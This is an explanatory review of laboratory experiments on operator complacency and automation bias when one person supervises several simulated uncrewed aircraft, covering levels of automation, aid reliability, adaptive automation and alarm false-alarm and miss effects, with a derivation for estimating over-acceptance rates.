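# Complacency in laboratory studies of one operator supervising several uncrewed aircraft

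## What the experiments test and how complacency is measured

Controlling one uncrewed aircraft from the ground often takes several people. Military planners would like one person to look after several aircraft, which would save trained staff. This can work only if the aircraft do most of their own flying. The person's job then becomes supervisory control, which means monitoring largely automatic systems and stepping in from time to time. Since about 2000, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the US Air Force, the University of Illinois and elsewhere have studied this job in simulators. They put one participant in charge of several simulated aircraft, let the automation make mistakes, and count how many the participant catches.

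The usual worry about such a job is complacency, a term from aviation safety that has never had an agreed meaning there. The NASA report *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) quotes a 1976 definition, self-satisfaction resting on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", and a 1981 definition, a psychological state with "a low index of suspicion". Both describe states of mind, which a simulator's log does not record, so a definition that an experiment can test has to concern behaviour. In that sense, operators are complacent when they check automation less often than the likelihood and seriousness of a failure warrant, and so miss failures.

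Prinzel's example is a Northwest Airlines DC-9-82 that crashed just after take-off from Detroit in August 1987, killing 154 people. The crew had not used the taxi checklist, which covers the flaps and slats on the wings, and the automatic take-off warning did not sound. Prinzel attributes the accident partly to complacent reliance on the aircraft's automation. That may be right, though one missed check doesn't show how often the crew normally checked or how often would have been enough. In a simulator, researchers can at least measure how often an operator checks.

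### A typical experiment

*Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, describes a typical experiment, conducted at MIT. Each participant supervised four unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs) at once. The mission was to destroy a set of air-defence targets, each within its own time window. One screen showed a map with the aircraft, their targets and waypoints, and threat areas that could change during the mission. Another showed each aircraft's status and health messages, the coming schedule and a chat window.

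The aircraft started with routes and targets already assigned. The participant watched their progress, re-routed them when something unexpected happened, and could request a later time on target if an aircraft was going to miss its window. Requests made 15 minutes ahead almost always succeeded, but last-minute requests had no chance of approval. Simulated commanders also sent questions through the chat window. Side tasks like this take up attention, as message traffic does in a real command post. The answers also let the experimenter measure workload and situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next).

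Twelve people took part, a mix of students, officer cadets and serving military personnel with an average age of 26. Each trained for 90 to 120 minutes and then completed two 30-minute test sessions. The pay was $10 an hour, plus a chance at a $50 prize. Testing twelve people for an hour each provides only weak evidence about rare errors.

Cummings and Mitchell describe the control of an uncrewed aircraft as a set of nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft in the air, the next takes it along its route, and the outermost handles the mission, including sensors, weapons and timing. Someone or something must also monitor the health of the whole system. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too, and a person who has to fly one aircraft by hand has little attention left for three others. The designers of this experiment therefore automated the innermost loop completely, so participants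 did no manual flying and instead made decisions about routes, targets and timing.

To study complacency, experimenters also need the automation to err at known times, so they usually script its errors. For example, a recognition aid mislabels a target, or a monitoring aid misses a fault. The automation's reliability is the share of cases in which it is right, and two basic measures describe how the operator responds when it is wrong. The failure-detection rate is the share of automation failures that the operator notices in time to act. The over-acceptance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts. When the aid is an alarm, researchers using flight simulations distinguish reliance (staying with other tasks while there is no alarm) from compliance (acting when there is one).

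Scripted errors test only part of a supervisor's job. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, lists five roles from the engineer Thomas Sheridan: planning, instructing the automation, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the outcome to plan better next time. A scripted failure in a half-hour session tests monitoring and intervening, but operators have little chance to learn as they would over months with the same system.

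### How much the machine decides

Experiments differ most in the level of automation, which is how much of a decision or action the machine carries out, from none to all. Sheridan and William Verplank laid out a ten-step scale for this in the 1970s, which researchers still use with small changes in wording. The table shortens a version that Chen and colleagues adapted from a paper published in 2000.

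| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Makes all decisions and acts, ignoring the operator |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if it "decides" to |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator as necessary |
| 6 | Gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 4 | Suggests one course of action |
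| 3 | Narrows the choice to a few options |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 1 | Offers no help; the operator decides and does everything |

Levels 5 and 6 of the scale matter most for supervising several aircraft. At level 5, management by consent, the automation proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator approves. At level 6, management by exception, the automation acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. When the operator is busy elsewhere, level 5 delays the aircraft but prevents a wrong action, whereas level 6 lets the wrong action go ahead.

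The MIT experiment had four versions of its scheduling aid, at roughly levels 1, 2, 4 and 6. The first listed times in a text table, and the second showed them on a coloured timeline. The third identified periods when several aircraft would need attention at once and recommended a change, such as moving one aircraft's time on target. This advice was good only locally and could create a new conflict later in the schedule, so an operator had some reason to look beyond it even when nothing had malfunctioned. The fourth armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action in a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand.

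Giving a whole system a single level of automation can mislead, since flying may be at level 10 while weapons release is at level 1. Cummings and Mitchell criticise earlier experiments with several aircraft for assigning one level across all the loops, because this makes it hard to tell which piece of automation had the effect. In their own experiment, they held the automation of the two inner loops constant and varied only that of the mission loop.

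### Constant and variable reliability

Laboratory studies of complacency predate the work on several aircraft, and one early study found little sign of it. In 1989, as Prinzel recounts, Thackray and Touchstone had participants monitor simulated air traffic for two hours with an aid that failed twice, once early and once late. Participants responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second, the opposite of what growing complacency would produce. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, then at the Catholic University of America, suspected that the session had been too short and that monitoring had been too easy because the participants, unlike pilots, had no other task.

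Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, therefore gave people more to do. Forty participants in two experiments completed four 30-minute sessions of a desktop flight simulation. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while automation handled a third task, monitoring the aircraft's systems. The finer details come from the same team's earlier technical report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), which describes a study of 24 adults with the same design, apparently the first of the two experiments.

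In the monitoring task, participants watched four gauges whose pointers fluctuated around the centre of a scale. Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, a pointer shifted off centre. Normally the automation lit a red warning and corrected the fault within 4 seconds. When the automation failed, no warning appeared and a green "OK" light stayed on. The participant had 10 seconds to notice the shift and press the right key before the fault cleared by itself.

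The experimenters varied whether the automation's reliability changed over time. For one group, the automation caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either 14 out of 16 (87.5%) or 9 out of 16 (56.25%), which left 2 or 7 per block for the participant. For the other group, the share switched between those two values every ten minutes. The team predicted that constant reliability, even at a mediocre level, would produce more complacency than changing reliability. This prediction drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, which holds that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and that each similar experience then confirms the view.

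The results matched the prediction. Both groups had detected faults well when they did the task by hand, and they did not differ significantly in the first block under automation. The variable group did significantly better in all eleven later blocks. Its failure-detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. According to the 1993 paper, detection under constant reliability became substantially worse at about 20 minutes. The experimenters turned the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the 1992 study, so participants had to handle every malfunction themselves. The constant group then improved but still did not reach the variable group's level.

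Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out some simpler explanations for the variable group's better detection. Reaction times did not differ between the groups, so the variable group had not traded speed for accuracy. It also did no worse at tracking or fuel management, so it had not improved its detection by neglecting those tasks.

The team was more surprised that the level of reliability made no significant difference. Participants with a constant 56.25% did about as badly as those with a constant 87.5%. The subgroups were small, and with two failures per block a person in the high-reliability condition could only score 0, 50 or 100%, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the effect it showed was of constant reliability, which does not fit later writers' use of it as proof that highly reliable automation makes people complacent. Even Prinzel, who reports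 the finding correctly at one point, writes two pages later that operators missed failures when the system was highly reliable. The 1992 report does suggest that complacency could limit performance with automation that is right at least 99% of the time, but the highest reliability in that study was 87.5%.

When the gauges were the only task, the effect disappeared, and participants caught failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or variable. This helps distinguish complacency from the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection performance over time during a monitoring task. If the 1993 effect had been only a vigilance decrement, it should also have appeared among people who had only the gauges to watch. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) cites a simulation of uncrewed-aircraft work in which the detection of threat warnings declined over a 32-minute task.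 It also describes the view of the psychologist Joel Warm and his colleagues that automation makes such a decline more likely because it turns an active controller into a monitor.

In a 1997 replication that Prinzel also describes, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested another simple explanation, that participants missed failures because the gauges sat off to one side. They moved the gauges to the centre of the screen. Detection was again poor when reliability stayed at 87.5%, but not when it varied.

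### Attention, and how often an operator ought to look

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later built these findings into a general account. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation or action without seeking the information that would show it to be wrong. It leads to errors of omission, when the operator fails to act because the aid gave no prompt, and errors of commission, when the operator acts on wrong advice. On this account, an operator has limited attention, and manual tasks draw it away from whatever the automation seems to be handling. The operator then gives too little attention to the raw data on the screen that would reveal the automation's mistake.

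The account explains well why the effect vanished when the gauges were the only task. It does not explain why changes in reliability should protect people, unless those changes pull their attention back to the gauges. Parasuraman and Manzey find complacency in both novices and experts and hold that simple practice does not remove it. They also hold that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

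Chen and colleagues cite a 2008 study of automation bias by Manzey and others in which about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from a fault-finding aid. That figure is a share of people, whereas an over-acceptance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. The two can differ widely depending on how many wrong recommendations each person receives.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to calling behaviour complacent. They wrote that doing so blames the operator for failing to detect signals, in a passage that appears in *Complacency*, an article from the aviation-safety firm Aerossurance. They argued that even an ideal monitor, who cannot watch everything, looks at a reliable instrument only now and then and will miss some failures that come and go between looks. A missed failure is therefore evidence of complacency only if the operator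 looked less often than was optimal.

A rough calculation with the 1992 set-up shows that a low detection rate need not mean poor monitoring. Suppose one glance is enough to spot a fault. Each fault lasts 10 seconds, so catching every one takes a glance every 10 seconds, or 60 in a ten-minute block. At 87.5% reliability, those 60 glances catch two automation failures, so each catch takes 30 glances away from the tracking and fuel tasks. Glancing half as often catches half as many failures, so the ratio stays the same. At 56.25% reliability, each catch takes only about nine glances. Whether catching a failure is worth 30 glances depends on the consequences of a miss, and in the simulation a missed fault simply cleared itself. If it isn't worth 30 glances, the best policy at 87.5% reliability is never to look at the gauges, and an ideal monitor would have a failure-detection rate near zero.

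The instructions strengthen the objection, because participants who rarely looked at the gauges were partly doing as asked. The experimenters told them that the gauges would be automated and that they should therefore focus on tracking and fuel management, but also that the automation was not completely reliable and needed supervision.

Still, two results weaken the defence of the constant group. An ideal monitor checks more often when failures are more common, but participants who had seven failures per block caught no larger a share of them than participants who had two. The variable group's automation was about 72% reliable on average, between the two constant values, yet that group caught more failures than the constant group with no measurable loss on the other tasks. The constant group therefore seems to have missed failures it could have caught with little or no loss elsewhere. This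 is only indirect evidence of complacency in the strict sense, because people who have seen reliability change have a good reason to keep checking, and a tracking score may be too coarse to register a few extra glances. A direct test needs a record of how often people looked and a stated penalty for each miss, and it becomes harder when operators must divide their attention among several aircraft.

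### Why dependence does not measure over-acceptance

When the automation gives advice, many studies report dependence, the share of all recommendations, right or wrong, that the operator accepts. With a good aid, most dependence is sound judgement, though a high rate can look like complacency. If an aid is right in 86.7% of cases, an operator who judged every recommendation correctly would accept 86.7% of them.

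If such an aid makes 1,000 recommendations, 867 right and 133 wrong, two operators could each accept 850 of them, one accepting only right ones and the other accepting all 133 wrong ones and 717 right ones. Both would have a dependence of 85%, but the first operator's over-acceptance rate would be 0% and the second's 100%.

Accuracy distinguishes the two operators. If the task offers two options, such as hostile or friendly, and the operator answers every item, then rejecting a recommendation means choosing the other option. The operator who rejects all 133 wrong recommendations gets 983 answers right, and the one who accepts them all gets 717. The same reasoning gives a general formula for calculating the over-acceptance rate from dependence and accuracy, which is useful because studies often publish those two figures but leave out the rate.

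Let r be the aid's reliability, D the dependence and A the operator's accuracy, all as shares of the total number of items. Let a be the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts, and w the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts, which is the over-acceptance rate. Then

D = r·a + (1 − r)·w

A = r·a + (1 − r)·(1 − w)

The second line holds because the operator answers correctly either by accepting a right recommendation or by rejecting a wrong one. Subtracting it from the first removes the unknown a:

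D − A = (1 − r)·(2w − 1)

and solving for w gives

w = ½ · (1 + (D − A)/(1 − r))

When dependence equals accuracy, w is one half: the operator accepts half of the wrong recommendations, which is no better than a coin toss, and accepts more than half if dependence exceeds accuracy.

Take the invented values r = 0.867, D = 0.85 and A = 0.80. The difference D − A is 0.05, and dividing it by 1 − r, which is 0.133, gives about 0.376, so w is about 69%. This operator accepts slightly fewer recommendations than a perfect operator would and is right on 80% of items, but accepts about 69% of the wrong recommendations.

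Because the formula divides by 1 − r, it magnifies any error in D or A more as the aid becomes more reliable. If the 0.85 and the 0.80 are rounded figures, the true over-acceptance rate in the example could lie anywhere from about 65% to 73%. For an aid that is right 99% of the time, the same rounding could move the answer by 50 percentage points in either direction, so a direct count of accepted errors would be needed. The formula also overestimates the over-acceptance rate when either of the two conditions fails. If the experimenter scores unanswered items as errors, or if there are more than two options, an operator can reject a wrong recommendation and still not give the right answer, which lowers accuracy even though the operator hasn't accepted bad advice.

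## Air Force Research Laboratory experiments on how much the aid decides

Since the early 2000s, the US Air Force Research Laboratory at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio has run a long series of experiments on the level of automation. Most kept the operator's job the same and changed how much of it an aid did. Participants sometimes missed the aid's errors, as would be expected if they were complacent. They also lost time checking the aid closely, and in some conditions they seem to have lost track of which steps it was doing.

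### Manual control, consent and exception

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had twelve participants carry out a target-finding mission with one, two or four simulated aircraft. Each participant used manual control, management by consent and management by exception. One group had a decision aid that was always right, while the other had one that was right 95% of the time. The experimenters did not tell participants which aid they had. They measured mission efficiency and how many wrong recommendations participants caught, and collected ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust.

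Management by consent appeared to give the best performance scores, the best ratings of situation awareness and the most trust with up to four aircraft, according to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), an MIT review of experiments with several vehicles. However, the effect of the automation level on workload, situation awareness and trust varied with the other conditions. When the aid was less reliable, trust fell as the number of aircraft rose, but it improved when participants took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

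Complacency is only one possible explanation for the weaker results under management by exception. An operator who failed to veto a wrong action may have trusted the aid and not looked, or may have been busy with another aircraft, and mission scores and ratings can't distinguish between the two. Errors were also rare. Only one of the two groups encountered any, and an aid that is right 95% of the time makes one error in 20 recommendations. The experiment is better evidence that people worked well when they had to approve each action than that they stopped checking when they didn't have to.

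In 2004, Ruff and others published a follow-up to the 2002 paper. In their review, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite both papers for the finding that higher levels of automation made performance worse, but they give no separate results for the follow-up. They cite only the 2002 paper for the advantage of management by consent, so their review is weak evidence that the follow-up reproduced that advantage. Much of the evidence for management by consent comes from the original twelve participants.

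Management by consent also adds work as the number of aircraft grows, because the operator must answer every proposal. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that this could overload a person supervising several aircraft. In MIT's own scheduling work, management by exception could improve performance.

An intermediate level of automation can also do well for reasons unrelated to checking. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013), the laboratory's review of its work from 2008 to 2013, describes an aid for operators who switch between the cameras of two aircraft far apart. In the plain version, the picture changed at once. In the other two, the display zoomed out to a synthetic overhead view and then in to the second aircraft. One did this automatically, pausing overhead for two seconds, while the other let the participant move the overhead view and choose when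 to zoom in.

The zooming display helped participants decide where to point the second camera, and results were better with the version they partly controlled. But that version also let them study the overhead view for longer. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that a longer pause might give the automatic version the same advantage.

### The ALOA simulation

Much of the laboratory's later work used ALOA (Adaptive Levels of Autonomy), a simulation developed by the firm OR Concepts Applied. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (Johnson, Leen and colleagues, 2005) defines several levels of automation for each of four tasks: allocating work to aircraft, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons. Experimenters can therefore automate one task heavily and leave another mostly to the participant, rather than having to give the whole system a single level. Wohleber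 and colleagues later used the same simulation for a two-hour study.

Miller (2013) describes the participant's job in detail in *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology. New targets arrived five times in each 15-minute trial. The participant first allocated them to aircraft that carried the right sensors, then asked an automated router for new routes and approved one for each aircraft. The participant then had to inspect the routes on the map, because the router could send an aircraft through a heavily defended area or away from its targets.

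The participant also had other tasks to attend to throughout. They had to analyse 30 images per trial, each within 20 seconds. A red aircraft appeared on the map 17 times, and the participant had 10 seconds to click on it each time. Warning lights also changed colour 17 times, and a simulated commander asked questions by chat.

In Miller's version, the aids were right 80% of the time. They gave a wrong answer for six of the 30 images, left at least one target unassigned in one of the five allocations, and proposed at least one unsuitable route in one of the five reroutings. The experimenters trained participants to find and correct these errors and told them that the automation was "good but not perfect".

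### Time spent checking the router

The laboratory's first ALOA experiment, which Calhoun, Draper and Ruff published in 2009, was mainly a check that the simulation worked. Participants planned routes at three levels of automation while supervising either one aircraft or three. They took longer when automation was high. Ruff and Calhoun attribute the delay to the time participants spent verifying the imperfect aid.

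If that explanation is right, the result reflects careful checking rather than complacency. An operator who just trusted the router would have approved its routes fastest at the high level, where the least manual work remained. But the time does not show how well participants checked, since a person can study a route for a long time and still miss an error. It also does not show whether so much checking was worthwhile.

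Checking can cancel the benefit of automation. Suppose, using invented figures, that planning a route by hand takes 40 seconds, checking the router's proposal takes 35, and replacing a bad proposal takes another 40. If the router is right 80% of the time, an operator who checks every route spends an average of 35 + 0.2 × 40 = 43 seconds per route, slightly longer than planning by hand. An operator who approves everything unseen saves nearly all of that time but lets every bad route through. The automation then saves time only for operators who check less than fully, so a heavy workload will push them towards skipping checks. Ruff and Calhoun conclude that the interface should show the automation's reasons and make it quicker to work with, which would reduce the time a check takes.

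### When two linked tasks have different levels of automation

Calhoun and colleagues next examined allocation and routing together in another 2009 experiment. Participants always did the two tasks one after the other. Each task had either a low level of automation, with more manual selections, or a high level, with many steps automated. The experimenters also varied the router's reliability.

Participants finished both tasks faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. The laboratory uses the term "automation transference" for the effect of one task's automation level on performance on another. Performance on the image task also depended on how the other two tasks were automated. Ruff and Calhoun think high automation gave participants more time to follow the mission and deal promptly with new images. But participants reported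 a fairly low workload, so the experiment could not show how the automation would affect a busy operator.

In a follow-on experiment published in 2011, Calhoun and colleagues made some tasks more frequent and others harder. Again, participants did better on several tasks when allocation and routing had similar levels of automation. Ruff and Calhoun interpret this as evidence of mode errors, in which the operator acts on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. For example, after an aid completes most of an allocation, the operator might expect the router to do the same when it actually requires a manual selection.

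A mode error can look like complacency because in both cases the operator fails to do something while the machine is running. A complacent operator knows that the router is choosing the route but doesn't check it often enough, whereas an operator who makes a mode error is wrong about whether the router or the operator is choosing the route. A warning that the router is unreliable might help the complacent operator but would not correct a mode error, for which a clearer display of the current setting would do more.

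The evidence for mode errors is indirect, consisting mainly of worse performance when the levels of automation were mixed. Confusion about the automation's state is a plausible explanation, especially under the heavier workload, but participants in those conditions also had to switch between two ways of working, which can slow people down even when they know which setting is in force. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by pausing the simulation and asking participants what the automation was about to do.

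The same experiment produced the laboratory's clearest suggestion of complacency. Ruff and Calhoun report that participants seemed to become complacent at the higher level of automation. For example, participants missed a router error after a series of trials in which the automation had been reliable. At the low level, where participants did more of the routing themselves, the router's reliability affected their performance less.

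This fits what Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993: people using automation with constant reliability missed more of its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. A run of correct routes may have led participants to stop inspecting them, but it also gave them a good reason to inspect less often, so we cannot tell from a missed error whether they inspected too little.

The finding is consistent with the slow checking in the first routing experiment. Participants in that experiment spent time verifying an aid they had reason to doubt, while the missed error in the later experiment came after a period without errors. Participants can therefore check the same router carefully or become complacent about it, depending on its recent performance. Workload may also matter, because participants with more tasks waiting have less time to keep checking when they have recently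 found no errors.

Ruff and Calhoun then repeated the experiment with two changes and published the results, also in 2011. They varied the reliability of the allocation aid as well as that of the router, and they had participants inspect each route on the map rather than just confirm the routing parameters. The automation level of one task again influenced performance on others. This result is better evidence for transference than for any one explanation of it. Ruff and Calhoun called for a more systematic study of level and reliability together.

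Another ALOA experiment, with twelve participants, tested whether personality was related to the use of automation. Many relationships were statistically significant. Participants who scored high on the questionnaire's Emotion trait were more accurate at routing at both levels of automation, but more accurate at allocation only when allocation was highly automated. Such results are fragile because comparing five personality traits with speed and accuracy on two tasks at two levels of automation gives 40 comparisons, and about two of those would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if personality had no effect. The experiment gives little basis for selecting operators who would resist complacency.

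### Automation that adapts to the operator

If high automation makes operators more likely to miss errors and low automation overloads them, a system might change the level as their needs change, an approach called adaptive automation. The laboratory tested a version that gave more help when the operator's performance fell and returned work to the operator when it recovered. Only the image task changed level, but the system judged performance on five types of task.

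In the first trial, from 2011, Calhoun, Ward and Ruff compared adaptive automation with automation that stayed at one level. Participants did better on the image task and on other tasks when the level adapted. They also preferred the adaptive version and felt that it reduced their workload. The adaptive design was meant to keep operators involved, but the system raised the level more often than it lowered it, which tended to leave them at the level where complacency was more likely. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that the aid improved performance at the high level, making the criterion for returning to a lower level harder to meet.

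In 2012, Calhoun and colleagues changed the criteria so that the system would lower the level of automation more readily. According to Miller, it took three poor performances to raise the level from its starting point but only two good ones to lower it. Participants were still faster and more accurate on the image task than with a constant level, and they spent more time at low automation.

These gains show that adaptive automation can improve performance, but not that it reduces complacency. A participant can analyse more images correctly because the aid supplies more right answers, without catching more of its wrong ones. Miller describes a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy that bears more directly on complacency. They moved an engine-monitoring task between the automation and the participant in ten-minute blocks and found that adaptive automation could raise the failure-detection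 rate.

The benefit might also come from the change of level itself, which may draw the operator's attention back to the task whether or not it comes at a useful moment, much as changing reliability may have done in the 1993 experiment. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested this idea with 24 participants. The level changed with performance for one group, while for the other it changed after set amounts of time, at a rate taken from an earlier trial. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups.

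That result is consistent with a benefit from change alone, but supports it only weakly. With 24 people in two groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The group whose level depended on performance also had significantly more changes, so the groups differed in both how often the level changed and what triggered the changes. Ruff and colleagues recommend a yoked design, which would pair participants so that one person's performance sets the changes for both.

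Operators can also set the level themselves, which is called adaptable automation. Kidwell and colleagues compared this with the adaptive version in 2012. Participants who could choose the image task's level were slightly better at detecting changes on the map but took slightly longer over the images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that choosing a level helped keep people alert but added some work. More extraverted participants tended to choose management by exception and less extraverted ones management by consent, so an operator's preferred level may reflect temperament as much as workload.

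Another weakness of the trigger in these trials was that it measured only how fast people worked. One participant in the 2012 trial reported dealing quickly with the warning lights because they were easier than the images. This kept the level of automation low and made performance look good while the remaining tasks suffered. A system that adapts to speed alone can withdraw help from someone who is neglecting the harder work.

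Miller tried to correct this by giving important tasks more weight. Thirty-two participants, 26 of them military employees, each completed three trials. For half of them, a slow response to the red aircraft counted five times as much as a slow response to a warning light, while for the others all tasks counted equally. The weighting made no significant difference to performance, but it made the level change seven to nine times per trial instead of about four. Even so, participants in the weighted group were significantly less surprised by what the automation did. Frequent changes therefore need not confuse people if they can see why the changes happen, although Miller changed the level of only one task and displayed each change on the screen.

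Miller's figures for the image task also suggest how people used the aid. Participants had to count green diamonds among other shapes. The table shows average accuracy at each level for both groups combined.

| Level of the image task | What the aid offered | Images answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Eight possible counts, with no recommendation | 62% |
| Medium | The same eight counts, with one recommended | 72% |
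| High | One recommended count to accept or reject | 86% |

Because the aid was right 80% of the time, someone who accepted every recommendation at the medium level would have been right on about 80% of the images. Participants were right on only 72%. They must have failed to use at least a tenth of the correct recommendations, either by choosing another count or by running out of time, and more than a tenth if they corrected any of the wrong ones. Using the aid too little therefore lowered their accuracy at this level.

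At the high level, participants did better than the aid alone, so they must have rejected some of its wrong recommendations. Their accuracy of 86% doesn't show how many. If they accepted every right recommendation, they also accepted about 70% of the wrong ones. If they rejected every wrong recommendation, they also rejected about 18% of the right ones. Their over-acceptance rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 70%.

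Even that range is rough, because it assumes that the aid was wrong on 20% of the images participants saw at the high level. On average, the image task was at that level for only about two minutes of a 15-minute trial, enough for about four images and fewer than one wrong recommendation. The system also accepted its recommendation automatically if the participant did nothing for 20 seconds, so some wrong answers may have been accepted without anyone looking at the image.

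## Monitoring aids that give false alarms or miss failures

The Air Force aids mostly proposed routes or answers, which the operator could inspect. An operator with an alarm must also decide how far to trust it when it is silent. At the University of Illinois, Christopher Wickens, Stephen Dixon and their colleagues tested how missed failures and false alarms affect people who have other work to do. Their participants missed many faults when the alarm was unreliable, but the alarm had correctly signaled some of those faults, which suggests distrust rather than complacency.

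### The reliance-compliance model

An alarm sounds when a measurement passes a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer real faults but produces more false alarms. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) write in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* that designers generally prefer a low threshold.

Joachim Meyer proposed in 2001 that false alarms and misses affect different parts of the operator's behaviour. Suppose an operator searches a camera picture for targets while an alarm monitors some gauges. As long as the alarm catches every fault, the operator can ignore the gauges while it is silent and give the camera full attention. This behaviour is called reliance. If the alarm starts to miss faults, the operator has to glance at the gauges even when it is silent. Much of the harm from misses therefore falls on the camera search, because each glance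 takes time away from it and the operator finds fewer targets.

An operator who trusts the alarm turns to the gauges as soon as it sounds, which is called compliance. After many false alarms, the operator may finish inspecting a target first, double-check the gauges before responding, or ignore the alarm altogether. False alarms therefore mainly harm the response to real faults, an effect often called "cry wolf."

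In the simplest version of the model, misses change only what the operator does while the alarm is silent, and false alarms change only what the operator does after it sounds. This would be sensible behavior, because an alarm that never misses a fault can be trusted when it is silent, however many false alarms it gives.

A complacent operator relies too much on the alarm and keeps watching the camera feed, even though the alarm misses enough faults to justify checking the gauges. An operator who ignores a real alarm also misses a fault, but from relying on the alarm too little. Both lower the detection rate, so to tell them apart an experimenter needs to know whether the alarm sounded and, ideally, where the operator was looking.

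### Alarms and autopilots with one or two aircraft

In the Illinois experiment that Dixon, Wickens and Chang published in 2005, pilots flew two aircraft as well as one. The same team's 2003 technical report, *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang), appears to be the fuller account. Its abstract gives the number of pilots as 24, but the method and statistics are consistent with 36. All the pilots were aviation students with at least a private pilot's licence.

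Each aircraft had its own monitor, joystick and keypad. A mission had ten legs, each ending at a target that the pilot had to inspect and describe. On the way, the pilot searched the camera image for a camouflaged bunker and watched four gauges whose bars sometimes drifted into a red zone. These faults lasted about 30 seconds and then cleared themselves.

One group of 12 pilots steered by hand and had only visual displays. A second group also steered by hand but heard spoken instructions and an alarm for each fault. The last group had an autopilot but no alarm. Every pilot flew one mission with a single aircraft and one with two.

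| Group | Faults detected, one aircraft | Faults detected, two aircraft | Bunkers found, one aircraft | Bunkers found, two aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, visual displays only | 85% | 73% | 57% | 40% |
| Alarm and spoken instructions | 92% | 98% | 45% | 28% |
| Autopilot | 93% | 83% | 92% | 79% |

With the alarm, pilots noticed faults in under 4 seconds on average whether they had one aircraft or two. Without an alarm or autopilot, they took about 7 seconds with one aircraft and 11 with two. The alarm did not help them find more bunkers. The model implies that the alarm should have helped somewhat by freeing them from watching the gauges, but they still had to steer by hand.

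The autopilot improved the search for bunkers, partly because it flew straight to each target and so brought every bunker into view. Pilots with the autopilot also found a larger share of the bunkers that appeared on screen, which suggests that it gave them more time to look.

Adding a second aircraft produced a statistically significant fall in fault detection only in the autopilot group. This is not evidence of complacency about automation, because the autopilot did not monitor the gauges and the manual group's fall was slightly larger, though not significant. Wickens and colleagues also describe no errors by the alarm or the autopilot, so the experiment shows how reliable aids affect performance but not how well pilots catch an aid's failures.

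An unanswered alarm may reflect an operator's priorities as much as a limit on attention. In a 2002 single-aircraft experiment, an alarm improved fault detection during normal flight but not while pilots were closely inspecting a target. Wickens and Dixon thought the inspection might have absorbed the pilots' attention completely. In a later experiment, the best two pilots in each group of six could win $10 and $5, and detection with the alarm was nearly perfect even during inspections. Wickens and colleagues infer that the earlier pilots had chosen to finish one task before starting another, though other differences between the experiments could also have contributed to the better detection.

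### Where pilots looked when the alarm made errors

In the 2005 eye-tracking experiment, Wickens and colleagues made the alarm fail. Thirty-nine student pilots each flew only one aircraft, with much the same tasks as in the two-aircraft experiment. Ten faults occurred over the mission.

One group of pilots had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm gave three false alarms and missed one fault, and a fourth's missed three faults and gave one false alarm. Both imperfect alarms counted as 60% reliable because each made four errors for ten faults. The experimenters told pilots whether their alarm was perfect and, if not, which error it tended to make.

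| Measure | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time looking at gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Time looking at camera picture, low workload | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Camouflaged targets found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Faults detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faults detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
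| Delay before first look at gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

The effect of misses on attention fits the model. Pilots whose alarm missed faults looked at the gauges about three times as much as pilots with a perfect alarm, and more than pilots with no alarm. They also spent less time looking at the camera picture and found fewer targets, though the overall difference in targets found was only marginal (p = .10). At least under low workload, these pilots were not complacent.

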